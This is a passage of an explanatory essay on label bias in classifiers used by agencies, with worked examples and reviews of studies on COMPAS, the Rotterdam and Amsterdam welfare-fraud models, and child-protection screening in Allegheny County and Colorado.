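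Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an audit study of 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The auxiliary variable was the résumé's quality, as classified by the researchers who wrote it. The method estimated that 1.6% of employers' decisions were unfair, with a confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.4%. Almost all the unfairness was discrimination against Black applicants, and much of it came from a cluster of applications for sales representative jobs.

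Because names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés were equally deserving by design, which makes this a much easier test than a real agency's files. A simpler calculation gives the same total. Half the résumés had Black-sounding names, and raising their callback rate by 3.2 points to close the gap would change 1.6% of all decisions. The method is useful here mainly for suggesting where the discrimination happened.

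### How much label bias would overturn a finding

An analyst who can't defend such assumptions can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion.

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 families in one group. Staff recorded 150 of them as in need, and the classifier flagged 100 of those. It also flagged 150 of the other 850, a false positive rate of 17.6%. In a second group, whose labels the analyst trusts, the rate is 15%, so the classifier seems to treat the first group more harshly.

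But staff may have missed some families in need in the first group. If the classifier flagged a missed family, the flag was correct, but the records count it as a false positive. If staff missed 27 families and the classifier flagged all of them, the actual false positive rate would be 123 out of 823, or 14.9%, and the finding would be reversed. Staff would have to miss only 15% of the families in need (27 of 177) for this to happen. If the classifier flagged none of the 27, however, the false positive rate would rise slightly, to 18.2%. The analyst therefore reports a range of rates for each possible number of missed families.

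*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives such ranges for several fairness measures and applies them to criminal-justice data, where the recorded label is rearrest and the true outcome is reoffending. To keep the analysis simple, the paper assumes that the records are correct for Black defendants and that police missed some reoffending by white defendants.

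In the COMPAS data, a chi-squared test showed no sign that the scores were miscalibrated by race (p = 0.49). But if police had missed just 20 white reoffenders, all with a risk score of 8 out of 10, counting them would have made the scores fail the test. If missed reoffenders made up no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score, it would have taken 30.

Sensitivity analysis can also weaken a finding of unfairness. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a risk model seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The difference was far too large to be chance. Police had rearrested 13,552 white offenders, and the difference would disappear if another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, which would be only 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

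Fogliato and colleagues also examined the argument that COMPAS's unequal error rates simply reflect unequal base rates. They supposed that white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants and that police had missed the difference, 12% of white defendants. For most ways of distributing the missed reoffenders, the gaps in error rates would be larger than those in the records. So an analyst can't assume that gaps would shrink if the groups turned out to have equal need.

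Deriving formulas by hand for every fairness measure and every kind of error is slow, so *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates the process. The analyst draws a diagram of what affects what, sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, and adds anything else known about the data. A computer then searches for the fairest and least fair results consistent with these assumptions, and the analyst repeats the search with a higher limit. The method can also handle people missing from the data and agency decisions that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank sets on a loan.

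Fawkes and colleagues used it on 14 common fairness datasets and found that small amounts of error could make many fairness measures uninformative. Statistical parity, which uses no labels, was the most robust. Equalised odds was more fragile, and measures that compare how often flags are correct were the most fragile. With up to 5% of the labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing, one classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds could violate it by the maximum amount the measure allows.

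These worst cases occur only if the errors fall on the records where they distort the result most. Further assumptions narrow the range of possible results, but they can give false confidence. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that label errors in the COMPAS data depended only on a defendant's race and true outcome, the range for the share of reoffenders the tool missed shrank to a single number. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that the analyst can see which ones the result depends on.

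Sensitivity analysis doesn't measure how much label bias there is, so the analyst has to compare the tipping point with other evidence. The 6.9% tipping point in the Pennsylvania example is small compared with the disparity in Michigan. If investigators there had removed at-risk white children as often as at-risk Black children, about 43% of those removals would be missing from the actual records. The Michigan figures are uncertain and concern a different decision, but they suggest that a fairness finding with such a low tipping point is not safe.

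### Screening the wording of case files

Language models make it practical to search the text of files for bias, as well as the labels. *The "10th Juror"* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks sentences from Dutch government documents for biased wording. It retrieves relevant law and guidance, then prompts a language model to review the sentence from nine standpoints, such as disability, migration and welfare. If the sentence concerns a group that none of the nine covers, the system adds a tenth. It then uses a further prompt to weigh the reviews. If it finds bias, it proposes a minimal rewrite and checks the new version.

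With the best-performing model, the system found about 90% of the sentences that experts had labelled as biased and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others. The same model with a simple prompt wrongly flagged 15.2% of them. The system still performed well when the researchers replaced familiar biased terms with new ones, while smaller models trained on the original sentences did much worse.

These results concern wording, and the researchers did not test whether any decision was fair. An investigator can record an unjustified finding of neglect in neutral language, or describe a mother with contempt and still be right that her child is in danger. Screening could help an agency choose which files to review, especially if hostile descriptions are more common for one group. But rewriting old files would destroy evidence that a reviewer might need. Miao and colleagues say the original text must be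 kept, and warn that officials could use such a tool to make a discriminatory policy sound neutral without changing it.

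## Whether changing or correcting the labels removes the unfairness

Some researchers treat label bias as a measurement error that can be corrected once it is known, like a scale that reads two kilos too high. On this view, an agency could repair its classifier by changing the outcome it predicts, the weight each record carries in training, or the features it uses. All of these repairs require some knowledge of the error, which an agency usually can't get from its own records.

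### Predicting a different outcome

The most direct fix is to train on a better label. As Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) recount in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the hospital algorithm could become more accurate and more equitable by predicting medical need instead of spending. This works if the new label's errors differ less between groups than the old label's. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they had records of both cost and illness for the same patients.

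Allegheny County had no such check in 2018, when its tool stopped predicting new reports and predicted only removals. The developers' worries about custody disputes and racial disproportion in reporting were good reasons to doubt the old label, but they don't show that removals are less biased.

The worry about racial gaps in reporting may not apply to the children the tool scores, because they have all been reported already. Even if there is a large racial gap in who gets a first report, the gap in who gets another can be small. Among investigated children in Michigan, new investigations were slightly more common for white children, while removals were about 50% more common for Black children. Changing the target from new investigations to removals there would have raised Black children's scores relative to white children's.

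The Michigan figures show that changing the target can make label bias worse, even when the developers choose the new target partly to reduce racial disparity. Pennsylvania may be different, though, and a new report is not quite the same as a new investigation.

### Reweighting the records

An agency without a better label can keep the labels it has and change how much each record counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that staff try to be accurate but have a bias for or against a group, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. If closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then in the simplest version of this assumption the bias multiplies the odds of a positive record by the same factor for everyone in the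 group.

Weights can cancel that factor. The method gives each protected group a number, λ, and sets

weight of a positive record = e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

weight of a negative record = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

At first λ is 0, so every record has a weight of a half. The developer trains the classifier and compares the group's predicted rate with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too high, the developer lowers λ, recalculates the weights and trains again, repeating these steps until the two rates match.

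Suppose staff investigate 1,000 families in each of two groups. Some families have a single reported problem and others have several.

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| One problem (600 families) | 60 recorded as in need (10%) | 150 recorded as in need (25%) |
| Several problems (400 families) | 100 recorded as in need (25%) | 200 recorded as in need (50%) |
| All families | 16% | 35% |

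Group one's labels are correct, and group two has the same true need. In group two, the odds of a positive record are 1 to 3 for families with one problem, when they should be 1 to 9, and 1 to 1 for families with several problems, when they should be 1 to 3. Staff have tripled the odds in both cases, so the right value of e^λ is one third.

Positive records in group two then get a weight of 1/4 and negative records a weight of 3/4. For families with one problem, the 150 positive records count as 37.5 and the 450 negative ones as 337.5, so the weighted share in need is 37.5/375, or 10%. For families with several problems, it is 50/200, or 25%. Both figures are correct, and the developer hasn't changed any labels.

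The developer had to specify that the two groups should have equal rates, which is also the main assumption of the desert-decision method. If 35% of group two were really in need, the same weights would cut its predicted rate to 16%, and the predictions would miss more than half of that need.

The result also depends on which groups the developer lists as protected. If the list contains both, the method lowers group two's rate and raises group one's until both are about 24%. Statistical parity holds whether the shared rate is 24% or 16%, so the method can't be used to determine whether staff recorded too much need in one group or too little in the other. That question was also unresolved in Michigan.

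Real bias also does not always multiply everyone's odds equally. Suppose staff had correctly recorded 25% of group two's families with several problems as in need, and had made all their mistakes about families with one problem, recording 250 of those 600 as in need. Reweighting would still bring the group's average down to 16%, but it would put the risk at 20% for families with one problem and 10% for families with several, when the true figures are 10% and 25%.

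Jiang and Nachum compared their method with other ways of making classifiers fairer on five standard datasets. It had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. In the COMPAS data, the violation of statistical parity fell from 0.20 to 0.02 while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. In data on crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so they can't show whether the classifier's predictions came closer to the true outcomes.

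One experiment tested reweighting on images of handwritten digits, for which the correct labels were known. The researchers relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2. A classifier trained on these labels identified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the correct labels. Reweighting raised the figure to 96.2%. However, the researchers had given the method the true proportion of 2s, which was 10%. An agency that knew the equivalent figure for each group of families would already have settled most of the dispute about its labels.

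### Correcting for known error rates

The main method in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) requires two error rates for each group: the share of people in need whom staff miss (m) and the share of other people whom staff wrongly record as in need (f). It doesn't require the groups to have equal need.

Training normally charges a model a penalty for each bad prediction. Let L₁ be the penalty if the person is in need and L₀ the penalty if not. The corrected penalties are

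for a positive record: ((1 − f) × L₁ − m × L₀) / (1 − m − f)

for a negative record: ((1 − m) × L₀ − f × L₁) / (1 − m − f)

The adjusted penalties, averaged over staff's random mistakes, equal the penalties that correct labels would have produced. In the example of the 2,000 families, staff missed 20% of group two's families in need and wrongly recorded 5% of the others as in need. Each positive record therefore counts as 1.27 positive cases minus 0.27 negative ones, and each negative record as 1.07 negative cases minus 0.07 positive ones. With these weights, the group's 125 positive and 875 negative records add up to 100 positive cases, the true number.

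If the agency instead entered error rates of 50% and 2%, which fit the files equally well, the same records would add up to 219 positive cases.

Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates with confident learning, which works for scattered mistakes but does not identify consistent bias as error. They tested the method on data in which they had randomly flipped labels at a different rate for each group. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between groups' true or false positive rates, measured against the original labels.

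| Dataset | No correction | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, two groups | 8.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest, four groups | 12.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Violent rearrest, four groups | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| German credit, two groups | 2.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

The correction quadrupled the gap in the German credit data even when it used the true error rates, so bad estimates of those rates can't be the cause. The researchers attribute the increase to the dataset's small size of 1,000 records. The correction subtracts one large, noisy quantity from another, which leaves a lot of noise in a small sample.

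A second method in the paper, which needs only the sum of the two error rates for each group, closed the gap in the German dataset completely. But its accuracy was 70%, the same as a lender would get by approving everyone, since 70% of the borrowers in that dataset are good risks. Approving everyone would also eliminate the gap, without distinguishing good risks from bad ones.

Correcting labels that were already sound also made the model less fair and less accurate. When Wang and colleagues applied the main method to the income data without first flipping any labels, the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points and accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. They warn against using their methods just to make a model look fairer.

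Adding a fairness constraint without changing the labels can harm predictions for the group whose labels are correct. In another test on the income data, researchers flipped 30% of women's labels, left men's labels untouched and required equal true positive rates for men and women. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

### Leaving out features that predict the error

Some features carry more information about how staff record people than about what those people need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that including a useless feature can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers usually include every feature they have because they assume that useless ones are harmless.

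Suppose two families each have two earlier reports. Teachers and health visitors report half of the incidents they could report in the first family's area, and a quarter in the second's. The second family has probably had more incidents, because two reports there usually take more incidents to produce. If the best estimates are five incidents for the first family and seven for the second, and next year is like the last, the first family can expect 2.5 new reports and the second 1.75, even though the second has more incidents.

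A classifier that is trained on reports and uses area as an input will correctly predict more reports for the first family. If the agency reads this as a prediction of danger, it will rank the two families in the wrong order. Without the area, the classifier would give them the same score, which is closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models that include the feature as a simple weighted term. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other features, this feature is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The model then predicts the true outcome more accurately without the feature. The agency can calculate the feature's association with the proxy from its files, but it has to make an assumption about the association with the true outcome.

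Using data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county, the researchers show how much depends on this assumption. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and a second that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows who really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. The first model predicted it better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the second did better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

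The hospital data allow a test against a recorded measure of illness. Both models predicted future costs, but one used 150 features and the other left out past costs and demographic details, which reduced the number to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. (For privacy, the public version of the data is synthetic, though it imitates the original.)

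This result also changes how to read the ACLU audit's finding that the Allegheny model ranked children almost as well without juvenile-probation data. The auditors measured this against removals from the home, which are the proxy. Dropping the data could have improved how well the model ranked children by actual danger. Still, dropping features did little to narrow the racial gap in that audit, so it would probably be a small part of any fix.

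### Scoring cases against a rubric

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* offers no procedure for finding the harmful features. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, instead include only features that experts consider relevant.

Researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and they treated these scores as correct. The researchers then added bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5.

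Models trained on essays and reference letters usually convert them into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that summarise a text. Nobody chooses what these numbers represent, and they contained a lot of information about gender. A model using them rated a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, the figure was still 81.3%.

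The paper derives a rule for biases that, like this one, depend only on a person's group. The bias a model inherits is the difference that the labels make between the groups, here 2b, multiplied by how much more likely the male version of an application looks to be from a man than the female version. With ordinary embeddings, the second factor was 0.91, so if b is 1, the biased labels add about 1.8 points to the predicted score when an applicant's apparent gender is changed from female to male. At the highest level of bias, the model admitted almost no women.

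Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items, such as grades, past courses and work experience. Language models scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained a new model on those scores. The rubric scores revealed little about gender (61.7% on the same ranking test), and the new model inherited almost none of the bias. The classes it selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

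The repair has a clear limit. The researchers tested it by giving extra points to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The model still gave the male and female versions of an application the same score, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the extra points increased. The model could learn to overvalue an applicant's degree because the rubric included it.

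Child protection has more bias of this kind than the main experiment did. A rubric for neglect might cover who looks after the children at night, whether there is food in the house and how many earlier reports there have been. If people report Black families more readily, counting earlier reports would bring the bias back. The other two items depend on what an investigator chose to look for and write down. A rubric could stop a classifier from using a neighbourhood's name or an investigator's tone, which would be a real improvement, but it can't restore facts that the investigator left out.

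### More records with the same labels

Agencies often respond to unfairness by collecting more data about the group that the classifier seems to serve badly. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) shows how this can backfire. The researchers tested *active learning*, in which software chooses which cases people should label next. Some versions choose cases partly to reduce a gap between groups.

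In one experiment, the recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers simulated a different "true" label, such as what people deserve to earn for their skills, by changing some women's labels to positive until women and men had the same rate of positive labels. They began with 10 labelled people and let the software request up to 200 more. The classifier was more accurate for women when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as the data grew, but it was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated true labels, and that gap widened. Software that uses the recorded labels to find the disadvantaged group would therefore have identified men as the group to help.

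The researchers found the same pattern with real human labels. About ten crowd workers had judged each of 1,471 Twitter posts for offensive language. For each post, the researchers kept the label from the worker with the largest gap in accuracy between posts in African American English and other posts, then compared the results with more careful labels. As the classifier learned from more posts, the measured gap approached zero while the actual gap grew.

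The labels are clearly the cause of the unfairness here, since the researchers knew both the recorded and the intended answer for every case. A classifier trained on very little data is probably too crude to learn the labellers' bias well, and more data let it do so. But the Twitter experiment is a deliberate worst case, and the errors would probably be less extreme in an office where several people label each file.

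### Crime predictions in Bristol

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* by Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) might seem to show that repairs fail on real government data. The researchers predicted crime rates in the wards of Bristol, England. In this study, predictions are unfair if their error, measured against the recorded crime rate, differs between wards with a high share of some ethnic or religious group and wards with a low share.

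They tried four remedies: duplicating records from the smaller set of wards, blending records to create new ones, adding random noise to features, and reweighting. For the four groups in their main results, they tested each remedy with four types of model and two ways of dividing the data. Only nine of the 128 combinations reduced the gap by more than 25%. Some made it much worse. With a neural network, for example, adding noise increased the gap between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents from 13 to 24 crimes per 1,000 people.

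Bo and colleagues conclude that the unfairness comes from the data, pointing to accumulated historical bias, census figures updated only once a decade, and changes in the city. More than half the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. The rules on free school meals changed in 2018, and recorded crime fell during the pandemic lockdowns. Three of 64 combinations worked when they trained on 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, and six worked when they mixed the years at random.

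The changing population can't be the whole explanation, since 58 combinations failed even with the years mixed. The small number of wards in some categories probably contributed. The researchers divided wards at the midpoint between the lowest and highest share of each group, so one or two unusual wards, such as a city centre with many students and bars, could make up most of the "high" category. Duplicating their records would add no new information.

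The study provides little evidence about label bias. None of the remedies estimates how recorded crime differs from actual crime, and the researchers had no separate measure of crime to check against. A model could predict police records equally well in every ward and still reproduce any bias in those records.

### Rotterdam's fraud labels

Two Dutch cities provide more direct evidence, because both trained classifiers on their own past investigations of people claiming welfare. Rotterdam began using its model in 2017 to score its roughly 30,000 recipients, and investigated those with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 people a year. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data.

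The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model could therefore learn to classify people who struggled with Dutch paperwork as likely cheats, even if every investigator had applied the rules correctly.

The people in the training data were also unrepresentative of the city's welfare recipients, so the city probably had not picked them purely at random. As in the hotline example, nonrandom selection could distort a group's risk scores in either direction, depending on how much suspicion it took for the city to investigate the group's members.

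Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the model's scores. It did the same with other variables. Being a woman, young, a parent or less fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. But the journalists had no figures on how accurate the scores were for each group, so they couldn't tell whether the higher scores came from biased findings, from the choice of whom to investigate or from real differences.

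The scores were not very informative for anyone. The city's evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If checking 100 random people finds 20 violations, checking 100 people chosen by the model would find 30. Correcting the labels would not have helped much if the features contained so little information about fraud.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had found that some of the data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. The city said its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores before the pause and ended benefits for hundreds of them.

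### Amsterdam's attempt to repair its model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, predicted whether a new welfare application was "investigation-worthy", a judgement that staff had previously made themselves. It used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of cases.

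Like Rotterdam, the city trained the model on past investigations. It acknowledged that staff had interpreted "investigation-worthy" subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports. These figures for the original model come from totals the city supplied after running the newsroom's tests on its own data.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
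| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, and the last row suggests that it was harsher on Dutch applicants. The figures also imply that staff had recorded about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. The 18-point gap in flags was larger than the 13-point gap in labels, so even perfect labels might not have removed the unfairness.

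The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

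Under the old manual process, staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model's errors followed a different pattern, so it had not simply copied the mistakes staff made in choosing whom to investigate.

To reduce the unfairness, the city reweighted the training data as Jiang and Nachum's method would. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those whom staff had recorded as worth investigating and more to those whom staff had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

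### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the repaired model on all new applications for about three months. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city says it started in April.) The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier gap. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city had not tried to correct differences by gender.

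According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim of better performance is hard to assess because the model fully replaced the manual process during the pilot, so the city had no manual decisions from the same months to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports' figures also have a weakness, because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran the tests.

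The excess investigations probably came from how the training data was sampled. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. The city flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. If the model's scores were accurate for a population in which half the cases are positive, but the true share among applicants was 7%, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. A higher threshold could have prevented the excess investigations without any change to the labels.

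The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. The city had tested its weights on applications from 2021 and 2022, and the people who applied in 2023 may have been different. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of women and 10% of men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the city would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 of each, the difference would not be statistically significant.

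Biased labels could also have affected the pilot's results, because staff decided which flags were wrong. The pilot, like the old manual process, had more recorded mistakes about women and Dutch applicants. If staff were quicker to confirm suspicions about men and non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those groups' false positives would appear in the records, whether staff or the model had flagged them. A random sample of applications, checked by people who didn't know the applicant's sex or nationality, would have helped to separate these explanations.

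The city had also received advice to stop. In March 2022 its participation council, a body of residents and interest groups, objected to features such as year of birth and to using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The developers removed some features in response. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had asked to follow the project, advised the city to end the project because the benefits did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

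The responsible alderman stopped the project that month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council later agreed with the decision. Few classifiers could meet that standard, and the manual process that Smart Check was meant to replace had not met it either.

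## Whether people are treated more equally once a classifier is in use

Stopping Smart Check did not guarantee that Amsterdam would treat applicants equally. Knowing that a label is biased isn't enough to tell whether people are better off with a classifier, because unaided staff may be more biased than a model trained on their records, and staff who see a score can overrule it.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 families have equal need, and staff without a classifier investigate 400 families in group one and 500 in group two. A classifier trained on biased labels recommends investigating 420 and 480. It is biased against group two, but an agency that followed it would cut the gap in investigation rates from 10 percentage points to 6. Staff can make a fair classifier's results unfair. If a fair classifier recommended 450 investigations in each group, and staff overruled 100 in group one but 20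 in group two, they would investigate 350 families in group one and 430 in group two.

The useful comparison is therefore between an agency's decisions with and without the classifier. Researchers have made several such comparisons in child protection.

### Allegheny County before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses Allegheny County's records from 2010 to 2020 to study what changed when the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

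The main sample ends in September 2019, before the pandemic, and contains 79,725 reports for which screeners could choose whether to investigate. The researchers compared reports involving at least one Black child with reports involving white children but no Black children. If the screening rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool, any change in the gap after August 2016 is the tool's effect. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

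| Gap between reports involving Black and white children | Before the tool | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the report for investigation | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| The same, for similar reports with equal scores | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| The same, for similar reports with scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Investigators remove a child within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The scores in the second and third rows come from a later version of the tool, which the researchers applied to both old and new reports.

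The racial gap in screening narrowed most among the highest-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default, leaving less room for discretion. If the county investigated every high-scoring report, there would be no racial gap among those reports, even if the scores were based on biased labels. But if biased labels pushed too many Black children into the high-scoring group, the county would still investigate too many of their families.

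For removals, the researchers added a control group of reports that state law requires the county to investigate. The tool can't affect whether those families get an investigation, so any change in their removal gap must have another cause. Between 2015 and 2019, the gap fell by 1.8 points among reports screened with the tool and by 0.1 in the control group. The difference is 1.7 points, or 48% of the original gap.

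The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a narrowing of 3.5 points to almost zero. The screening results can't be checked in a similar way, because screeners send every report in the control group for investigation. Another reform in 2016 could therefore explain part of the change in screening. The overall screening gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring reports seems to have lasted.

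Investigators don't see the scores, so the tool could reduce the removal gap only by changing which families they visited. The removal rate for reports involving white children barely changed relative to the control group. If the estimates are accurate, most of the narrowing came from fewer removals in reports involving Black children.

The racial gap also varied less from screener to screener once the tool was in use. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 reports in each period, the variance of the gap was almost five times as large before the tool as after it. This fits the argument that a classifier reduces inconsistency, but some of the variation may be noise, because a screener with ten reports about each group would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points on the gap.

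### A randomised trial in Colorado

Randomly deciding when staff can see a score makes it possible to separate the score's effect from the effects of other reforms. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that did this in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Vaithianathan's team built the tool, which rates the risk of removal within two years on the same scale of 1 to 20.

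Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial randomly assigned families to two groups, and workers could look up the score only for families in one group. The score never triggered a default decision. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

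Teams with the tool chose different families to investigate within the same range of scores. Oddly, they did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. The children they left uninvestigated later suffered less harm than those left uninvestigated by teams without the tool. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

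There is much less evidence on race. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Siblings share a decision, so the number of independent decisions was even smaller. Across all scores, the tool reduced the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

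Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by half or more, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a problem with a software command.

### The county's own evaluations

Allegheny County also commissioned evaluations from researchers at Stanford University. The first, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the tool and related policies may have slightly lowered one measure of accuracy. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, describe the same evaluation as suggesting that decisions to investigate became more accurate, especially for white children, so a tool that improves decisions on average may still help one group more than another.

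*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compares about 31,000 children reported before the tool was in use with about 20,000 reported after October 2019, when the county was using a revised version. The share of reports that screeners sent for investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because they sent more reports about high-scoring children. Among investigated children, the share removed from home within 180 days fell by 2.7 points. It also fell by 1.5 points among children whose investigations were required by state law, so the tool probably explains less than half of the decline.

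Racial gaps in screening and in decisions to offer services generally narrowed. Over the following 180 days, some gaps narrowed and others widened. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, and that the pandemic makes the results even harder to interpret.

Allegheny County DHS describes the results more confidently in its summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). It cites "suggestive evidence" that the racial gap in removals disappeared entirely, although its table does not mark that result as statistically significant. The summary also leaves out the gaps that widened.

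The summary describes a "striking alignment" between this evaluation, the Colorado trial and a draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Two of the results behind that claim have since weakened. The reduction in the removal gap was 73% in the draft but is 48% in the published version. The summary also lists the Colorado trial's reduction in hospitalisation gaps as significant, but the trial's researchers no longer claim that it is.

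### Staff with a score and the score on its own

Research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) seems to suggest the opposite. They found that Allegheny's screeners kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been if the county had simply followed the tool. Critics can cite this as evidence that the tool is biased and staff have to correct it, while supporters cite Rittenhouse and colleagues as evidence that the tool reduces bias in staff decisions.

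Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with staff before they had it. Cheng and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with a hypothetical county in which the tool decides alone. If the screening gap were 11 points for unaided staff, 8 for staff with the tool and 14 for the tool alone, both studies would find a smaller gap for staff with the tool. The county's second evaluation compares unaided staff with staff who used a revised tool under new policies during a pandemic.

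Grimon and Mills estimated all three gaps for the Colorado county. To simulate the tool deciding alone, they selected the highest-scoring 30% of the children whose teams could not see a score, a share that matched the real investigation rate. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when staff used the tool than they would have been if the tool had decided alone, although some of the differences were imprecisely estimated. Letting the tool decide alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff investigated.

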